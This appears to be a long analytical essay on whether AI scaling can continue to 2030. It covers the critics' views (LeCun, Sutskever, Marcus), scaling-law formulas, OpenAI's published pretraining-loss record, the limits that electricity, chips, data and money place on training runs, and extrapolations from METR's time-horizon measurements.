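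Doubters didn't stop the research from being published either. Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017. GPT-3 convinced many people that scaling worked, and the paper on it won a best-paper award in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The paper had 31 authors, so the project didn't need a whole generation of researchers to take part.

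GPT-3 is a useful case for estimating how much time doubt could have cost.

| What GPT-3 needed | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of billions of words of text | Before 2014, on the web |
| The transformer | June 2017 |
| Chips such as Nvidia's V100 | 2017 |
| A smaller model that showed the approach was promising | GPT-2, February 2019 |

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Roughly 320 V100 chips running at a quarter of their top speed could do that in a year. The same job would have taken more than 9,000 of the best chips of 2014. It would also have required the transformer and software for running that many chips together, neither of which existed yet.

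A team that was certain about scaling in mid-2017 might have built something like GPT-3 up to three years earlier than May 2020. Doubt probably caused a shorter delay than that, because engineers needed part of that time to learn how to train such large models. Altman says GPT-2 was the first model to make clear that scaling was fundamentally right. By his account, even the people most committed to scaling had no strong proof until about 2019, some fifteen months before GPT-3.

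Doubters could have slowed the field much more than this only if they had controlled every large budget. LeCun didn't control even Meta's. He was its chief AI scientist, and it trained and released LLMs despite his doubts. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he also shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, the technology behind every LLM. Given that work, it would be strange to say that he held AI back on balance.

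Some dissatisfaction with existing methods also helped. The leading language networks before 2017 were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and were slow to train. If everyone had been content to build bigger LSTMs, nobody would have invented the transformer. Altman could fairly answer that he was complaining about people who said scaling would fail, whereas the transformer's inventors were looking for a design that would scale better.

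### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun left Meta to build world models at a start-up called AMI Labs, and in July 2026 he was still calling LLMs a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He restated his case in Seoul on 12 October, six days after OpenAI released its 372 mathematical results. He said that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes him as saying that language had turned out to be easy for machines to understand and reality hard.

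An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A model that predicts every pixel uses much of its capacity on details, such as the flicker of leaves, that are unpredictable and usually don't matter.

LeCun's approach is meant to avoid this. One network turns camera images into a description that leaves out most of the detail. Another predicts how that description would change after a possible action, such as pushing a cup. To plan, the system predicts the results of many actions and picks the ones that would bring it closest to its goal.

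LeCun also compares the data LLMs train on with what a child sees, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). A large LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain. The child has therefore seen about 115 terabytes, as much data as the largest models are trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

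The sums are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Much of what a child sees is repetition, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, while a good textbook condenses years of other people's work into a few megabytes. People born blind get none of this visual data, yet they grow up as intelligent as anyone else. A model trained on about as much data as a four-year-old takes in has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the number of bytes is a poor guide to what a system can do. LeCun's argument works better as a claim about which skills will be missing, because text contains little of what plumbers learn by working with their hands.

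In a study posted on 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero say their experiments show that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. If so, that would be good evidence that size can't make up for the wrong kind of data in such tasks, but it wouldn't show that the small model could replace an LLM at programming or mathematics.

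The Riemann proof hasn't changed LeCun's mind. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that when Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive was a funny sort of superintelligence. Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in several cities, but only in limited areas. In Seoul, LeCun was more careful, saying that nobody has built a Level 5 car, one that can drive anywhere a person can, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

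This matters a great deal for the strong reading of Altman's 2030 forecast, which includes physical work. If LeCun is right, bigger LLMs won't fulfill that reading, and Altman's concession about robotics suggests he may partly agree. This matters little for the weak reading, because a machine that can't drive a car can still prove theorems that generations of mathematicians failed to prove.

### Sutskever's return to research

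Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist while it built its early GPT models, so he clearly once believed in scaling. But in a late-2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the "age of scaling" was over and that research had to lead again, according to *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* (Trencseni, 2025). He thought that the returns from larger models were flattening and that the supply of good human writing was limited.

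He was more worried that models score very well on tests but "generalize dramatically worse than people" in unfamiliar situations. He suspected that developers contributed to the problem by tuning models until the test scores looked good. He expected the next big advances to come from new designs and new ways of learning, perhaps including something like the emotions and taste that help people judge whether they are on the right track. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is trying to find them.

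At about the same time, Altman said on the Conversations with Tyler podcast that he expected GPT-6 to bring a step in science as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A year later, after Astra's results in mathematics, his forecast looks much better than the rival view that progress was flattening.

But Altman could be right about the progress and wrong about its cause. If most of it came from new training methods, then research drove it, as Sutskever said it must. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has disclosed too little about how it built these models. The odd mistakes that models make with pictures also suggest Sutskever was right that they don't generalise as people do.

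### Marcus on tools and checkers

Besides scaling up text predictors, developers of modern AI systems add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and connect the models to tools and to programs that check their work. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts, so he sees some of these additions as progress toward that combination.

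In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found encouragement in the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. While playing, Astra wrote compact notes recording where objects were and what each control did. Marcus called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product was building symbolic world models. But if Astra learned to do this in training, believers in scaling can also cite the result as support for their view, because no engineer had to build the symbols in.

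*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, provides a small piece of evidence for combining symbolic and neural methods. Their program, which contains no neural network, solved 13 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it scored 31.5 percent on a contest leaderboard, which they say is better than either method alone. They don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

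Marcus was more suspicious of OpenAI's October results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or merely a clever use of the proof checker Lean, with no wider use. OpenAI had said too little for anyone to know. Three days later, Leech and colleagues reported that only 42 percent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, though Lean may still have played a large part in the model's training. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them, so Marcus's complaint about secrecy was justified.

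Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AI could not have produced it without Alpöge's guidance. Claude also relied on Lean's library, mathlib, which holds more than two million lines of computer-checked mathematics that people built up over years. Medicine and business have no comparable library. In 2024 Marcus had predicted that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right.

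His point about guidance doesn't fit the October results, most of which took a single prompt, as Torres notes. Marcus also compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude models for many other kinds of work. It isn't yet clear whether these models can become as good at that work as they are at mathematics, without a checker to verify their answers.

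A bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, may help settle this. At the end of 2024 they chose ten hard tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. One task is to convert published proofs, with little human help, into a form a computer can check. The Lean proofs of that autumn suggest AI is close to doing this, if it hasn't already.

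### Altman's own search for a breakthrough

Altman is less attached to today's methods than his Stanford remarks suggest. In about March 2026 he said he would bet that researchers will find a new architecture that is as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs. He advised using AI to help look for a "mega breakthrough." He has also said that developers will rewrite their process for training models.

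Marcus took Altman's remark about architecture as an admission that AGI requires a breakthrough, and contrasted it with Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Altman didn't say that a breakthrough was necessary, and someone can believe that better architectures are possible while still expecting the current one to lead to AGI. But the remark makes it harder to say that researchers seeking alternatives are failing to accept the data.

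Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "scaling". In the narrow sense, it means training the same kind of text predictor on more text with more chips. Few people on either side now think that would be enough. In the broad sense, it means putting more computing power into whatever works best, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and new architectures. Altman's recent remarks fit the broad sense, while Sutskever and Marcus mostly attack the narrow one, so they disagree with him less than it seems.

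LeCun disagrees with Altman more substantially, because he thinks starting from an LLM is a mistake. An LLM-based robot that could learn to wire an unfamiliar house as quickly as an apprentice would be strong evidence against LeCun. If AMI Labs first built a robot that could do this without an LLM at its centre, Altman would have to concede much more than that robots need world models.

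## Why do models improve with scale, and can that last until 2030?

Larger language models trained on more text predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough for engineers to plan around. Companies can probably keep scaling until about 2030, though each step costs far more than the last, and the first serious obstacle is likely to be getting enough electricity to the right places. OpenAI's record shows this kind of progress was slow for nearly three years, then suddenly sped up in 2026.

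### What loss measures

A base model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model sees the first three words, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 2.30 if it was 10 percent. The average penalty over a large body of unseen text is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

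Loss also measures compression, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to the tokens it predicts are likely. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91, which would compress a million tokens of code to 164 kilobytes. A loss of 0.76 would reduce that to 137 kilobytes.

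To predict better, a model has to learn whatever makes text predictable. In code, it first learns to close brackets, then to use common functions, and eventually to recognize what the program is for. Common patterns come first because the training data has many examples of them, while rare ones take more data and more parameters to learn. This may be why each improvement takes more data and a larger model than the one before, but researchers have no agreed theory.

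### The formula

A simple scaling law looks like this:

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training. E is the irreducible part of the loss, which comes from unpredictability that no model could remove, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name. The rest of the loss is reducible. Researchers estimate E, a and α (the Greek letter alpha) by training a series of smaller models and fitting a curve to their losses.

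If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11 percent. The table applies this to an invented model with an irreducible loss of 0.4 and a reducible loss of 0.5.

| Computing power | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.397 | 0.797 |
| 1,000 | 0.354 | 0.754 |

Each row uses ten times as much computing power as the row above and reduces the loss by slightly less. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the original computing power.

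The value of 0.05 comes from a 2020 paper by the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. Some of the trends they found held while the quantities they varied grew more than ten-million-fold. They advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train bigger models. With ten times the computing power, a model should have about 5.5 times as many parameters but train on only 1.8 times as much text.

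That advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same computing power but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text.

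Hoffmann's fit included an irreducible loss, which Kaplan's main formula left out, and it implies an exponent α of about 0.15 for the rest. Ten times the computing power would then cut the reducible loss by about 30 percent. The exponent depends on the data, the training recipe and how researchers fit the curve.

### Why a smooth curve can hide sudden abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model could get much better at predicting the few tokens that decide whether a proof works while its average loss barely changed.

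Many tasks require a long run of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task without error only 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability to anyone who tests only the whole task.

Even scores on multiple-choice tests don't follow loss closely. They depend partly on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers, which loss doesn't measure.

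So an engineer can forecast next year's loss quite well without knowing what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that after OpenAI published its record, Yudkowsky said nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a problem for anyone who uses scaling laws to defend a date for AI surpassing humans, because that date depends on abilities.

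### Computing power after pretraining

Companies now also use computing power for reinforcement learning, where more of it lets a model make more attempts and train on harder problems. Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer. An answer that takes 20,000 tokens costs roughly 100 times as much as one that takes 200, but the model can use the extra tokens to correct mistakes.

A newer option is to put many agents on one problem, which Altman calls a new dimension of scaling. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 independent agents and 99 percent with 500. The real gain is smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer-checked proof but hard for a business plan.

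Pretraining loss does not measure gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If so, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier, based on the index makers' estimated trend of 16.6 points a year.

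Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect across 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good base models, newer ones scored 6.9 points a year higher on the index. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (plausibly 35 to 75 percent) would have continued even if pretraining had not improved. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to companies such as OpenAI.

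Some of these gains may be hard to repeat. The research group Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers adopted reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. These changes came too close together to separate their effects. One of Epoch's four measures, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers hadn't been training models for those conditions.

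The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which fits the idea that both got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. A company that spends 1 percent of its training budget on this method can increase that spending fifty-fold by raising it to half the budget. After that, the spending can't grow much faster than the budget.

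### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that the models had not seen in training. Altman called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Pachocki wanted developers to compare losses and agree on common limits. He accepted that competitors would learn something about OpenAI's position.

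The table shows the main figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
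| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers only about nine months, so its slope could change a good deal as OpenAI releases more models.

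The comparison is also with an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's base model was only slightly better than GPT-4's, which was nearly three years older, and that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Base models began improving again with GPT-5.3.

At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range in five or six months. At the old rate, it would take 2.7 to 3.6 years. Counting from November 2026, that would be between the summers of 2029 and 2030. OpenAI would therefore reach the range before the end of 2030 at either rate. Pachocki's expectation about what happens in that range is much less certain, for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

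### Is the acceleration real?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov's results count against this, because he got much the same result on code, web pages and other text. However, he was testing other companies' models.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4. When text is divided into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to guess. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the record understates progress in 2024 and makes the later speed-up look sharper. Mowshowitz raises this concern and adds that the test set is small, but doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. He is probably right that something changed, given how striking the mathematical results of autumn 2026 were.

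Broader measures of ability don't show a similar break. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesises that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A better base model might therefore not pull ahead by as much once every model is allowed to reason at length. For now, the sevenfold figure does not establish that AI is becoming more useful at seven times the pace.

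### Bigger runs or better methods?

If computing power grows by the same multiple every year, the formula predicts that loss will fall by a little less each year. For the fall to speed up, there must be an unusually large jump in computing power or better methods and data. Researchers often combine these as "effective" computing power, where a method that gets the same result with half the chips counts as doubling the chips.

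GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is the starting point for estimating how much effective computing power the 2026 rate would require. If α is 0.05 and there is no irreducible loss, lowering the loss by 0.022 in a year takes 1.6 times as much effective computing power, and lowering it by 0.156 takes 43 times as much. If α is 0.15 and the irreducible loss is 0.4, the larger reduction takes about 11 times as much.

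Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about four- or fivefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide range of 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain per year. Combined with fourfold growth in computing power, it gives about elevenfold growth a year in effective computing power.

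Under the first set of assumptions, OpenAI's progress in 2026 was nearly four times normal for the industry. Under the second, it was close to normal, and the slow years before it need explaining. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which set is right. Raschka says he would still like to see the same chart plotted against training compute.

*gw's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user gw (2026), offers an explanation that fits the near-normal case. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described Spud, its model of about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements in several larger runs, one after another, on chips it already had. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. It is also the simplest, because it requires no new source of progress. If it's right, the recent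 rate of progress will drop once OpenAI has caught up. The main alternative is that AI is now speeding up the research, in which case the rate could hold or increase.

Evidence from other models doesn't settle how much of the progress comes from scale:

- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released from 2022 to 2025. Among the best models, more training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance.
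- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Patel and Han's largest runs used about two million times less computing power than GPT-4, which may make designs look less important than they are. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that saves 10 percent in a small run makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Such gains depend on both scale and method, so they can't be cleanly divided between the two. OpenAI's acceleration probably came from both, as it applied a backlog of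 improvements and put a backlog of chips to use.

Anthropic has since released its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He too warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

### How large could a training run be in 2030?

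Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and roughly what fourfold annual growth would produce. Epoch's 2025 report *What will AI look like in 2030?* again concluded that scaling could probably continue until 2030.

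The 2024 study looked at four physical limits separately. Its ranges are wide because they depend on guesses about factory expansion, power plants and the usefulness of different kinds of data.

| Limit | Available for one training run by 2030 | Largest run, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts, across linked US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
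| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays as chips exchange results | Not applicable | 150,000 to 5 million times |

If α is 0.05 in the formula, a 10,000-fold increase would cut GPT-4's reducible loss by 37 percent. Its total loss would fall from 0.91 to 0.57 if none of it is irreducible, or to 0.72 if 0.4 of it is. In the second case, scale alone wouldn't quite reach Pachocki's next range, so OpenAI would also need the better methods it has already begun to use.

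### Electricity

A company that spread a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations over 200 days would need about 29 million H100 chips working at 40 percent of their top speed. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so the total is 40 gigawatts. If the chips of 2030 do five times as much work per unit of electricity, the same run would need 8 gigawatts.

The world can generate the 38 terawatt-hours that the imagined run would use. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about double the 2025 figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The run would take less than 4 percent of data centres' expected annual use.

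Getting 8 gigawatts to one company is harder. The agency attributes about three quarters of the growth to AI facilities, or roughly 44 gigawatts of continuous supply shared by all the world's AI companies, including the power used to serve customers. One training run would take almost a fifth of that. The first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, was planned at about 1 gigawatt.

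A developer can build a data centre faster than a utility can build transmission lines to it. The agency says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and that some won't be built. Companies can install their own gas turbines, but power equipment is scarce too. They can also split a training run between distant sites, which reduces the demand on any one grid but requires very fast links between the sites.

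### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory placed right beside it, and a packaging process joins the two. Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the tightest parts of the supply chain in 2024, and the International Energy Agency still lists both among the shortages holding back data centres.

A run of the size described needs the equivalent of 29 million H100s, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2030, so chips look less restrictive than electricity. They could still run short, because new factories take years to build, most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and companies also need chips to answer customers' questions. A war over Taiwan would immediately make chips the first limit.

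### Data

Hoffmann's results imply that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. By that rule, the model trained in the 2030 run would have about 41 trillion parameters and need 800 trillion tokens. LeCun estimated that nearly all the public text online comes to only 20 to 30 trillion tokens.

Models can train on the same text about four times before the benefit drops much. Even with that repetition, 30 trillion tokens would support a training run only about 200 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI's estimate for data is far higher because it starts from the whole indexed web and adds images, video and audio. Much of that material is repetitive or badly written, so the limit for human text probably lies between the two estimates.

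Developers have several ways around a shortage of text. Patel and Han's result suggests that selecting and cleaning text can help more than collecting more of it. Reinforcement learning produces its own data whenever a computer can check the answers. A shortage of text should therefore affect programming and mathematics the least, and have the most effect on skills that people rarely write down and computers can't grade.

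### Money

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment over four years with a target of 10 gigawatts. At that rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the 8 gigawatts for the imagined run would cost $400 billion. The company could use the same chips for other work afterwards. If they last five years, the hardware would cost $80 billion a year.

Electricity for the site would cost only about $4 billion a year, at $60 per megawatt-hour. Waiting for a grid connection will slow construction, but higher electricity prices won't slow it much, because a company that has already bought the chips will pay almost any price to switch them on.

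In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that he expected it to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. Plans on that scale assume that revenue will multiply several times over. Investors have believed this so far, but they could change their minds within weeks, whereas a shortage of electrical transformers develops over years. Amodei's worry that his company could go bankrupt if powerful AI arrives a year late applies to OpenAI too.

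### Which limit comes first?

Electricity is the most likely to limit scaling first, probably from about 2028, because grid connections are slow and equipment is scarce. It has the lowest range in Epoch AI's study, and the International Energy Agency already reports delays. This forecast deserves only moderate confidence, perhaps 60 percent. Memory and packaging could easily be tighter constraints, and a fall in investment could stop construction before any of these shortages matters. If scaling means only training on more human text, data is the first limit and may already be slowing progress.

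A limit wouldn't necessarily stop improvement. Suppose shortages cut the growth of training runs from fourfold to twofold a year from the start of 2028 to the end of 2030. The largest run would then be an eighth as large as it would otherwise have been. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, better methods would make up an eightfold difference in about two years. It could take longer if, as Davidson argues, many of the best methods bring their full benefit only in very large runs.

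## Do measured trends reach human level by 2030?

For software work with clear instructions and checkable results, measured trends reach something like human level before the end of 2030. At the latest rate of improvement, AI would complete year-long software projects by late 2028. For messier work, similar calculations give dates from 2029 to well into the 2030s. Nobody has a comparable trend for most physical work.

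The best-known trend is the time horizon measured by METR, the nonprofit that analysed OpenAI's loss record. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers and businesspeople share METR's chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, which is a broader claim than the chart supports.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Until recently, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result.

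METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each one, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

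Each AI model then attempts every task several times without help. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 percent.

GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model when Altman spoke in Berlin, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. For 80 percent success, its horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56, which gives GPT-5 an 86 percent chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour one.

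A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the model can keep working. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. Among tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

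A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A task of several hours might be debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem.

### The November 2026 results

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

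METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the models. In February, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

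The 3.6-month doubling time is much shorter than the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. Horizons rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 3.6 doublings in about 15 months, or one every 4.3 months, which is also somewhat slower than the 3.6-month rate. But the two horizons were measured on different tasks, and the same model could score lower on the newer, harder ones.

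Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that a program can't grade. Models are improving at it, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two clear weaknesses. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

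### Extrapolating to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. A model's horizon would have to double 6.2 times to go from 27 hours to that length. The table shows when this would happen if horizons kept doubling at METR's recent rate or returned to the slower long-run rate.

METR has found that 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at similar rates, so the same calculation works for the 80 percent horizon, though its starting point is less certain. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon, and Opus 4.6's was about ten times. If the ratio for the best current model is in that range, its 80 percent horizon is between 2.6 and 4.9 hours.

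| Target | Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task, 50% success | 27 hours | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One-year task, 50% success | 27 hours | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| One-year task, 80% success | 4.9 hours (estimated) | 8.7 | June 2029 | December 2031 |
| One-year task, 80% success | 2.6 hours (estimated) | 9.6 | October 2029 | June 2032 |

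This calculation depends most on the doubling time. By the end of 2030, the 50 percent horizon would reach about 180 working years at the faster rate and less than two working years at the slower one. No test could measure a horizon of 180 years, so the figure means little in practice except to show how far apart the two assumptions are.

Errors in the current horizon matter much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the dates by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the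 results.

A bigger doubt is whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult the 228 tasks were for 26 AI models. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

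Nobody knows how much harder tasks become as they lengthen from 27 to 2,000 hours. The difficulty might barely increase, if a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over a week can do the same over a year. Or year-long projects might depend on skills that shorter ones hardly require, such as remembering why a colleague rejected an idea months earlier.

### Why an index can't locate human level

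The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that it does not depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. It estimates that the top score usually rises by about 14 to 17 points a year, depending on the period. At that rate, the best model would score between about 230 and 245 at the end of 2030.

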